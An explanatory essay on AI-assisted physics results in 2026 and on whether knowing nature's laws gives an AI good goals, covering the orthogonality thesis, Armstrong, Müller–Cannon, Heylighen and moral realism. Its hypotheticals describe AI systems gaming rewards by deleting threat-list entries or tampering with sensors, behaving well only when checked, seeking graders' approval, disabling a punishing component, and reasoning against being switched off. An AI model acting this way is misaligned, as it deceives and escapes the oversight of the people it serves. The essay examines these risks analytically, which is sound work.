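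*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the usual result that these amplitudes are zero. In the usual argument, each of the n gluons contributes a vector that describes its polarization. With a convenient choice of reference, all these vectors are perpendicular to each other, so each must pair with a momentum instead. The equations contain at most n − 2 momenta, which is too few, so the amplitude is zero. But that choice of reference requires dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the momenta line up in a particular way, called half-collinear, and then the argument fails.

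The physicists worked out formulas for up to six gluons, by which point the formula had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed a simple formula for any number of gluons in one special region, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The model took 12 hours to produce the proof, and the physicists spent another week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). In that article, Alexandru Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, calls the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

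Anthropic (2026) describes the AI's part more narrowly. It credits the model with the formula, but notes that people chose the problem and that the idea of looking at half-collinear momenta came from earlier physicists. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so has a commercial reason to play down its success, but the paper itself also cites that earlier work.

The formula has led to more research, including *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), which extends the approach to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that the amplitudes still vanish in general and treats the half-collinear case as an exception. That case can't occur in ordinary spacetime because it requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time. The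 formula corrected a common belief about what an existing theory implies, but it is not a new law.

### The Yang–Mills claim

In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced two results about the equations of physics. On 8 September it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine reported. On 26 October it announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework for electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Physicists have used the theory successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that its equations make mathematical sense without approximations. Doing so is the first part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The second part, the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

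OpenAI did not publish the proof at first, but asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form an independent committee to examine it. The Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), names the other members as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied with the existence proof, according to the newspaper Mint. The proof comes with about a million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The physicists checked that the code was about the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which they released later.

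Checking that the code matches the claim is sensible, because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code proves the result.

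Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, rejects both OpenAI's account of the Yang–Mills result and the publicity around it. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten. That description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties, such as a mass gap. Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that some approximations of the theory on finer and finer grids approach a limit, but reveals little about the limit itself. Woit says that OpenAI has proved weak existence but nothing comparable to a mass gap.

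If so, OpenAI has not solved the first part of the prize problem, but the theorem may still be correct and important. In an earlier post, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit quotes Jaffe and Witten's view that even a construction in a finite space would be a major breakthrough. Witten told Mint that the new proof is a "very important milestone", though he doesn't expect it to change how physicists work. He thinks a proof of the mass gap is probably far off.

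The proof is impressive evidence that AI can establish difficult facts about a known theory. Physicists had already been relying on Yang–Mills theory for half a century, so the proof is not evidence that AI can find an unknown law.

### Has an AI found a new law?

No AI system is known to have found a fundamental law that experiments then confirmed. Chandra and colleagues say that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A November 2026 preprint written with Astra came closer to the kind of claim that would count. It concerned quantum gravity, where physicists still have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics. Readers disagreed about it almost immediately. One critic dismissed it because thousands of similar proposals had failed, while another reader thought it explained its ideas clearly.

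Neither comment shows whether the theory is true. Lean can't show that either, because it only checks that conclusions follow from assumptions. That is enough to prove a mathematical theorem, but a physical theory can be consistent and still be false.

That AI has not yet found a new law is weak evidence about what it will eventually do. The main theory of particle physics, the Standard Model, dates from the 1970s, and Троицкий вариант — Наука notes that it has faced no serious experimental challenge since. Human physicists have therefore had little success replacing it either, though they have had much longer to try.

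### Different theories can fit the same data

In the 19th century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's law predicted. Either the law was wrong or an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. This time the law was wrong, and in 1915 general relativity explained the discrepancy without an extra planet.

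Either an unseen planet, Vulcan, or a different law of gravity could have explained the figures for Mercury's orbit. A superintelligence might have thought of general relativity much sooner than Einstein did, but it would still have needed astronomers to look for Vulcan and not find it. Physicists face a similar choice today. Stars at the edges of galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can account for. Most physicists explain this by unseen dark matter, while a minority propose a different law of gravity.

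Preferring the simplest theory often helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct one. The simplest theory that fits the three frames of the falling apple is that everything accelerates downwards at one fixed rate, which is wrong on the Moon.

In some cases, no experiment could distinguish between rival theories. The physicist David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is deterministic and the standard version is not, yet both make the same predictions for ordinary experiments. An AI might never learn which is true. But it would predict the same results for those experiments with either version, so its choices there wouldn't depend on which one it believed.

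### The need for experiments

When rival theories do make different predictions, someone has to create the conditions in which those predictions differ. In the 1970s physicists proposed SU(5), a theory that elegantly unified three of the fundamental forces. Its simplest version predicted that protons would occasionally decay. Physicists watched huge tanks of water for years and did not see decays at the predicted rate, which ruled that version out. Better reasoning about the theory's mathematics could not have ruled it out.

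AI can run some experiments itself. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that at Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom, and it also collects the data. Claude can do a week of human work in one night. The experiment suits an AI because a computer controls every input and output.

Fundamental physics often needs equipment that nobody has. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm it until 2012, after building a large enough accelerator. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than that accelerator can reach. An AI might find indirect evidence in the sky or in old data, or design a cheaper experiment. But if no available evidence separates two theories of quantum gravity, greater intelligence alone won't reveal which one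 is right.

### Why knowing the laws does not mean predicting everything

A predictor that knows every law can still go wrong by leaving a body off its list. Chaos can defeat it even when the list is complete, because a small error about the present grows roughly exponentially:

**error after time t ≈ present error × 10^(t/T)**

The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that an error in the Earth's position along its orbit grows tenfold about every 10 million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres today would grow in 100 million years to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun. Measuring the present position a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 30 million years. The same problem limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks, because errors in measuring the atmosphere grow much faster.

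Chaos limits how well an agent can forecast more than how well it can act. A ship's captain doesn't need to know today where every wave will be next week, because she can look again and adjust the course. Some long-range predictions also remain possible. We can expect January in Oslo to be colder than July ten years from now, even though we can't forecast the weather there on a particular day.

The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle. Writing down the exact quantum state of just 300 particles that can each spin up or down generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists have to use approximations, which can also require a lot of computing power. In *Provably exact artificial intelligence for nuclear and particle physics* (2020), Phiala Shanahan of MIT says that physicists knew in principle how to answer many questions about protons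 and nuclei, but that even the largest supercomputers weren't powerful enough.

Better methods can reduce the computation required, and AI may find more of them. Shanahan's group used neural networks to speed up one step of such calculations by orders of magnitude. The gluon formula also reduces computation because it gives the answer directly, whereas the number of diagrams in the standard calculation grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. But the formula works only in one special region, and many calculations in physics may have no such shortcut.

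## Why knowing the laws does not supply a goal: the orthogonality thesis

A system that knew every law of nature and had the computing power to apply them all would still need a goal before it could choose anything. The best-known source for this idea is the Scottish philosopher David Hume. His *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that no conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from facts alone. The second is that a belief doesn't move anyone to act unless they also want something.

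### Hume's two claims

Hume complained that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs using "is" and then switch to "ought" without explanation. Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Orthogonality Thesis*. Someone who sees the sun shining, and knows that sunlight heats what it falls on, can work out that it is warmer outside. To conclude that she ought to go out, she needs a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold. That premise isn't a fact about sunlight, even if it is too obvious for anyone to mention.

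Hume's claim about desire concerns psychology and not logic. Suppose he was wrong about "ought", and someone found a valid proof from physics that people ought to go outside on sunny days. If belief alone moves nobody, a reader could accept every line of the proof and stay indoors. So anyone who thinks that knowledge of nature will settle what an AI does has to show both that the facts imply an "ought" and that a system which sees this will act on it. (Some moral realists, who think that certain moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, attempt both.)

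Facts still matter to choice under both claims. Hume allowed that reason can correct a plan that won't achieve its purpose or a desire that rests on a false belief, even though he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

### Steering an asteroid away, or in

Suppose an asteroid circles the Sun once a year at about 30 kilometres a second, and will hit the Earth in ten years. A spacecraft pushes it forward along its path, adding 1 centimetre a second to its speed. Over ten years, that extra speed alone would carry it only about 3,200 kilometres. But the push also changes the orbit, and this has a larger effect:

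1. The push raises the asteroid's speed by one part in 3 million.
2. The faster asteroid moves into a slightly larger orbit. Its average distance from the Sun grows by twice that fraction, or two parts in 3 million.
3. By Kepler's third law, T² = a³, the time it takes to go round grows by 3/2 of the growth in distance, which makes one part in a million.
4. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the asteroid comes round about 32 seconds later each time. After ten years it is more than five minutes late.

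In five minutes and a quarter, the asteroid covers about 9,500 kilometres. The general rule for a nearly circular orbit is

**shift along the orbit ≈ 3 × speed change × time**

The shift is larger than the Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometres, so this tiny push can turn a direct hit into a miss. (The actual margin also depends on the angle at which the two paths cross, and on the Earth's gravity, which draws passing objects in.)

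Now suppose another asteroid will cross the Earth's path five minutes too early to hit it. The same push would delay the asteroid by five minutes and cause a collision. The people planning the second mission would use the same laws and could use the same software.

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. They thought that deflecting one towards the Earth would be harder, though not by orders of magnitude. According to calculations they made with two colleagues, nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on course to hit the Earth in 2070. They recommended waiting to develop the technology until astronomers found an asteroid that posed a real threat. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disagrees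 about how much to worry, but accepts that the same technology could be used either way.

As with the delivery robot and the saboteur, the laws help determine how probable each outcome is, but not how much anyone values it. An AI that could do the calculation to the nearest metre would be better able either to defend the Earth or to attack it.

Fully understanding what an asteroid impact does would not by itself make an attacker give up the plan. Sagan and Ostro estimate that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people. Most of us would stop on learning that, because we already care about those people, but an attacker who wanted as many deaths as possible would find the estimate encouraging.

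### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends this point from one calculation to minds in general. He argues that a mind could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent it was. He says "more or less" because a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

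In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the fullest defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years every time it checked what the goal was. He therefore excludes goals that are unworkably complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence, but the thesis still covers goals such as counting sand and making paperclips.

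The thesis also relies on a narrow sense of "intelligence" that covers skill in choosing means but not the choice of ends. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pain, except for pain on Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Some philosophers would refuse to call a mind intelligent if its aims were unreasonable. Yudkowsky replies that if a machine can build structures around a star to collect its energy, it can do so whatever we call it.

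Hume's theory of desire would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can move people by themselves, contrary to Hume's theory, a strong enough desire for something else might outweigh them, or a highly intelligent system might never acquire them.

### Three claims under one name

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

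Bostrom makes the most modest claim, that minds with great capability and strange goals are possible. He adds in a footnote that builders may still find it hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal they choose.

Yudkowsky also defends a stronger claim, that designing such a mind would be no harder than the goal itself requires. He asks us to imagine that aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would build factories, do research and keep ourselves fed. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning at least as well.

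*Orthogonality*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of AI, gives a similar example about tiny titanium cubes. A parent who has to sell cubes to feed a family will keep selling them even if cubes are boring. In another mind, the same calculations about cubes could control its actions directly, without a family to feed or any payment.

This claim could be false even if the modest one is true. Perhaps a mind that wanted only paperclips would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, which would make it worse at thinking about other things. Yudkowsky accepts that this would refute his claim. But he thinks the mind would need no blind spot, because it would ask how many paperclips each action leads to, a factual question it can answer correctly, and never whether paperclips matter. This seems right for an agent that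 simply maximizes a number, but it is less clear for one that, like a person, sometimes wonders what to want.

The boldest claim is that training an AI system to be capable leaves its goals open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a careful version, which is that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. A much less careful version is that a system's capability gives no information about its goals. The word "orthogonal" suggests this reading, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". But even *Orthogonality*, which defends the thesis, grants that any training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

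| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Capable minds with almost any goal are possible | A proof that some ordinary goal cannot go with high capability |
| Such minds need no extra complexity | Evidence that wanting the goal for its own sake makes an agent a worse planner |
| Real training leaves goals open | Evidence that training for capability reliably produces similar goals |

### Armstrong's arguments

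Armstrong argues in three steps, from agents that exist only in theory, to AI at the human level, to AI far above it.

He begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L), so a program that is ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs by weight. No real computer could run AIXI, because the list of programs is infinite. But giving short programs more weight would lead it towards compact laws of nature wherever its observations contained traces of them. Its method is the same whatever we reward it for, whether that is an asteroid missing the Earth or hitting it.

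AIXI strongly supports the claim that such agents are possible in theory, but Yudkowsky points out that a computable relative of AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. If we rewarded it for asteroids that miss, its goal would be the signal that reports a miss, and it might get that signal by tampering with the telescope. AIXI therefore shows that the highest capability can be combined with any reward signal, which is not quite the same as any goal about the world.

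Armstrong moves from theory to machines that could exist in our universe by imagining an agent with unlimited resources that tries to design a capable machine with some goal G. If no such machine is possible, this designer must fail, and so must a human society that is highly motivated to build the machine and has a million years to do it. A society that organised itself to pursue G must fail too, since it would count as a capable system with that goal. It is hard to believe that a society could not organise itself to pursue a goal like making paperclips. The thought experiment is less persuasive for stranger goals, because even an unlimited designer can only build what is possible, and the dispute is about whether the machine is possible.

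The second step considers what people could build if they could build human-level AI at all. Humans have included saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions, so an AI modelled on human minds could have a very wide range of goals. Armstrong extends this range beyond goals that humans have had by considering a person with a gun to their head. They will work at almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. A programmer could put the roles of the gunman and the threatened person into one system, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and a capable part that works to avoid punishment.

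This supports the claim that people could build capable systems to serve many different goals. But in this design the capable part's only goal is still to avoid punishment, so it has a reason to disable the part that punishes it. Armstrong suggests that the capable part might adopt G as its own goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but only if it is enough like a human.

For superhuman AI, Armstrong argues mainly against convergence, the idea that all superintelligent systems designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Builders who wanted their system to have a particular goal would try to stop it from drifting towards any other, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts.

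His best argument uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers factual questions. Someone could connect an oracle to an ordinary AI with goal G, which would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that served G best. Together they would make a superintelligent system with goal G. Someone defending the Earth and someone attacking it could both ask the oracle where each possible push would send an asteroid, and they would get the same answers. Anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis therefore has to explain why nobody could build an oracle or use it this way. A language model that can solve research problems in physics is already a partial oracle. Its developers can train it to refuse some questions, but a refusal doesn't mean it lacks the knowledge.

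Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. He expects the developers of the first advanced AIs to aim at a narrow range of goals, and he doesn't say that trained systems will have random ones. He wants to warn developers that capability alone won't make an AI's goals good.

### A genie that understands the wish

Many people doubt that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could misunderstand what we ask of it. Writers on AI safety often answer with a story about a genie. A man wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and the result is a disaster. He assumes that the genie was too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to carry it out, or malicious. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood the wish perfectly and didn't care about it.

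For example, suppose engineers reward an AI for reducing the number of asteroids on a list of threats. The AI might delete entries from the list. It could know that the engineers wanted safety, and even predict exactly what they would say when they found out. That knowledge would affect its choice only if it wanted what they wanted, or if their reaction threatened its reward.

Telling an AI to become friendly once it is clever enough to understand friendliness does not solve the problem, because the early system needs some standard for recognizing friendliness, and its builders have to supply that standard before the AI is clever enough to help. If they get it slightly wrong, the later system will follow the wrong standard, even if it can see where they went wrong. They could prevent this if they knew how to make it care about what they meant, but then they would already have solved the problem.

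Critics say it is strange to imagine a machine that outwits everyone on Earth but thinks it can make people happy by doing something they all beg it not to do. This objection doesn't work against the genie story, because the genie isn't confused about what people want. The critics' argument about training is stronger. The story dates from a time when the people telling it expected that programmers would have to define "friendly" in code. Today's language models can use the word well long before they are superintelligent, and developers use this ability in training. For instance, they give a model a written "constitution" of principles, have it judge answers against those principles, and then train it on the judgments.

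This makes the problem look easier than it did in the original story, but a model could still know which answer the principles favor without being disposed to give it when nobody is checking. Training has to produce the disposition as well as the knowledge, and a model could also learn to seek approval from whoever grades it.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but not in the same sense. In their view, only a general intelligence, like ours but greater, could escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability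 to find ways to reach a given goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superhuman program for the board game Go. As long as it thinks only about moves on the board, it endangers nobody. It becomes dangerous when it can think beyond the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But they argue that a program capable of realizing this should also be able to realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Supporters of the usual argument assume the program can have the first thought but not the second, which Müller and Cannon consider arbitrary.

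Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider both thoughts, but that the question is whether it would accept them. A more intelligent system is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "important" means important for winning at Go, the claim that something else is more important is also false.

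He applies the same reasoning to reflection on goals. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. At that moment it can only judge the two goals by the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer changes its goal, and threatens to destroy it if it refuses. The maximizer agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

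This answers the charge of arbitrariness. The thought about being turned off helps the program to win, while the thought that other things matter more does not. But the answer assumes an agent with one definite final goal, and Häggström himself suggests that people revise their goals partly because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained AI might resemble us in this. Its goals might then change when it reflected on them, though Müller and Cannon give no strong reason to expect that they would change for the better. (Both sides recognize that the answer could be different if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals.)

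### Does intelligence need values of its own?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic because the two evolved together in animals. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it, so the taste is both a prediction and a value judgment. Vision also picks out dangers and opportunities and largely filters out the rest.

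Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs a filter like this, because there are far too many possibilities to examine. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. An agent that tried to work out the consequences of every possible action would never act. This is a version of the frame problem in AI. He concludes that an agent with a single overriding goal could not cope with the world, whereas one with many competing values could.

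A capable agent does need some way of telling what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that this filter has to come from many values, or from humane ones. The chess program AlphaZero doesn't search 30⁶⁰ games. By playing against itself, it learned to estimate which moves are promising, and everything it learned served the single goal of winning. Chess is much simpler than the world, so the example doesn't settle the matter, but people also focus on odd goals in the real world. If aliens paid someone to make paperclips, that person would soon learn to notice cheap wire and ignore the scenery.

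Heylighen could reply that this person's powers of attention come from an evolved mind with many values. That may be true, but it only concerns where the abilities came from. Häggström gives the example of a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next dose. The addict is using evolved abilities to pursue a goal that evolution never selected.

Heylighen's argument is harder to dismiss where it concerns language models. These models learn from text written by people who had values as well as knowledge, and he argues that they absorb both together. If someone asks a model for the most efficient possible paperclip factory, he says, it will never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

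This is an objection to the bold version of the thesis, about real training, and not to the modest version, which says only that capable minds with strange goals are possible. Heylighen overstates the objection because he assumes that the texts will rarely contain criminal plans, when crime novels are full of them. To predict such novels well, a model has to learn how a murderer would continue the conversation as well as how a decent person would. Learning from human text therefore enables it to produce either continuation, and later training and the user's request affect which one it produces.

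### Logical and statistical independence

Capability and goals can be independent in logic and still go together in practice. They are logically independent if every combination is possible. They are statistically independent if learning how capable a system is doesn't change how likely it is to have a given goal:

**P(goal | capability) = P(goal)**

Guide dogs show the difference between what is possible and what is likely. Nothing in logic or biology prevents a dog from being both vicious and very good at leading a blind person across a road. Yet nearly all working guide dogs are gentle, because trainers select and train them for temperament as well as skill. Anyone who knows a dog has qualified as a guide therefore has good reason to expect it not to bite.

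Similar pressures act on language models. From texts about poisons, a model learns which substances are dangerous, and often also that people want to keep them away from children, so it picks up the human concept of harm along with the chemistry. Developers then train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, partly because customers wouldn't pay for it otherwise. Among released models, the more capable ones may therefore behave better. Heylighen cites research suggesting that language models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even the titanium-cube maximizer in *Orthogonality* could get top marks in a written ethics exam without changing its goal.

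Yudkowsky notes that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them has some odd property has that many chances to be true. This is a reason to think that minds with almost any goal are possible, but it doesn't show that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, or how often people will build such minds. Developers start from human text and train towards behavior they want, rather than picking minds at random, and even their mistakes are likely to cluster around those starting points.

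A correlation among today's models also wouldn't be a law about intelligence, because it would depend on what the developers trained for and on whether their methods still worked for much more capable systems. Nor would it cover a case where someone took a model's published weights, the numerical settings of its network, and trained it further for sabotage. The model would start with the same knowledge of physics and the same concept of harm, but that person could train it to cause harm instead of avoiding it.

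## Whether full understanding would include moral truth and motivate the agent

A model that someone retrains for sabotage still knows what harm is. On one view, nobody could do this to a mind that understood everything, because complete understanding would include knowing what is right, and a mind that knew what was right would want to do it. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

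1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A capable enough reasoner would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who accepts a moral truth has at least some motivation to act on it.
4. Therefore, a capable enough AI would have the motivation to act well.

Häggström set out a version of this argument in 2018, and Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects it. The first premise is moral realism and the third is motivational internalism. Neither is a fringe view. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share who held both views could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than other philosophers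 to be internalists.

### Other motives can be stronger

Even if all three premises are true, the AI might not act well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of someone who believes she should drive a friend to the airport. She has some motivation to do it, but she may still lie and say she is busy. Even strong internalists, who think that a moral judgment always brings some motivation, allow that self-interest can override that motivation.

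We can put this in numbers. Suppose an AI values paperclips and also gives some weight, w, to morality:

**value of a plan = paperclips + w × moral value**

Internalism implies only that w, the weight the AI gives to moral value relative to paperclips, is greater than zero. Suppose a plan produces a million extra paperclips but is seriously wrong, with a moral value of −100. The AI will reject it only if w is above 10,000. If w is 1, the AI has a moral motive and will choose the morally better of two plans that produce equally many paperclips, but it will still do something this wrong for 101 extra paperclips.

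Bostrom's point that a strong enough desire could outweigh such a motive relies on this gap. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) replies in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* that an overriding desire for paperclips is less likely than it sounds, because developers train AI systems and don't write fixed desires into them. The blogger also argues that people overcome strong instincts, such as disgust, by thinking about them. They do, but a person who reasons her way out of disgust usually has another desire that supports her reasoning, such as wanting to be fair.

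Followers of Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher, would claim that no other motive could outweigh the moral one in a fully rational agent. Kant thought that reason alone could rule out some plans. Suppose someone borrows money by promising to repay it, but doesn't intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so her plan works only because other people don't act as she does. A capable AI could follow this reasoning and still make false promises, since it only needs other people to keep theirs. A Kantian would call the AI irrational. But rationality in this sense requires more than capability, so the argument would need a further premise that a capable AI would also be rational in this sense.

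The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that if rationality leads to morality, as Kant held, AIs that designed ever more intelligent successors would also be designing ever more moral ones. He doubts that we can count on this, because an AI may be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, and because that kind of rationality may already include morality. He leans more toward Hume than Kant, though he isn't certain.

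### Would a complete science include moral facts?

Suppose there are moral truths. Whether an AI would learn them by studying nature depends on what kind of truths they are.

Moral naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts, roughly as water is H₂O. Peter Railton, a leading naturalist, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his own body would want him to drink clear fluids instead, and Railton thinks this makes clear fluids good for Lonnie. In Railton's view, an act is right, roughly, if people would approve of it if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally.

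If Railton is right, an AI could learn a lot about morality from physiology and psychology. It would need more than the laws of nature, just as an astronomer needs to know where the planets are as well as Newton's law, but a complete science would cover everything it needed.

However, naturalism makes the third premise harder to believe. If it is a fact of physiology that milk would harm Lonnie, then a poisoner can know it too and will offer him milk for that reason. Railton largely accepts this. On his account, it can be true that someone ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of her present aims. The easier it is for a scientist to discover moral facts, the less reason there is to expect them to motivate everyone who discovers them, which may be part of why realists tend not to be internalists.

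Non-naturalists such as Parfit think that moral truths are not part of nature and are more like mathematical truths, so no scientific instrument could detect them. If they are right, an AI might know every law of physics and the position of every particle and still have to work out by reasoning whether lying is wrong. Understanding the laws of nature would not give it moral knowledge, although the same general intelligence might lead to both.

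Error theorists reject the first premise. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that moral claims are meant to describe facts, but that no such facts exist, so the claims are all mistaken, as are claims that someone is a witch. One of his reasons was that a fact that could motivate everyone who learned it would be unlike anything else in the universe. If he was right, an AI that completed physics would find no moral facts, and its knowledge would give it no reason to drop the goals it already had.

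The survey shows that most specialists are realists and so reject error theory, but majority opinion among philosophers isn't strong evidence on a question this difficult. Naturalism would most help the argument's second premise, and Kant's view would most help its third, but it is hard to hold both views at once.

### Would a better reasoner find moral truths?

Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI powerful enough to take over the world would have to know calculus and know that no bachelor is married, which are truths nobody learns by observing nature. If an AI can discover these by reasoning, he argues, it should be able to discover moral truths the same way. Nobody expects a superintelligence to deny evolution, even though we can imagine a being that does so and is brilliant at everything else. He thinks we should be just as surprised by a superintelligence that never noticed that suffering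 is bad.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also compares ethics with mathematics. If a proof is correct, humans, AIs and extraterrestrials will all reach the same result. She concludes that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them. She doesn't claim more than that because how anyone discovers moral truths would still be an open question.

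The best-known reason for doubting that we can discover them comes from evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. This would have happened whether or not it was true that parents ought to feed their children. Street argues that a realist then has two options, and neither is attractive:

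- The realist can say that evolution had nothing to do with the moral truth. Then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values turned out to be correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course.
- The realist can say that evolution led us towards the moral truth, perhaps because knowing it helped our ancestors to survive. But this competes with a simpler scientific explanation, that certain values helped people to have more children, and the simpler explanation doesn't mention moral truth.

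Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. If so, an AI with very different attitudes might have different truths about value to discover.

The problem also applies to an AI, even though it did not evolve, because something other than moral truth set the starting point for its values. Evolution had already influenced any values it learned from human texts, and the designers' choice of reward signal influenced any it learned from that signal.

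The most common reply is that reasoning can correct a bad starting point. Evolution gave us a rough sense of number, good enough to tell three lions from five. It didn't select anyone for proving there are infinitely many primes, yet Euclid proved it. Similarly, people who grew up believing that strangers matter less than their own tribe have rejected that belief by reasoning about it.

This comparison has a weak point in how moral beliefs are corrected. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, and an experiment in physics can contradict what everyone expected. But someone who stops believing that strangers matter less usually relies on another moral judgment, such as that similar cases deserve similar treatment, and evolution may have influenced that judgment too. Sekatskaya lists questions on which experts still disagree, including whether it is right to lie for a greater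 good or to legalize the sale of organs, and no proof has settled them.

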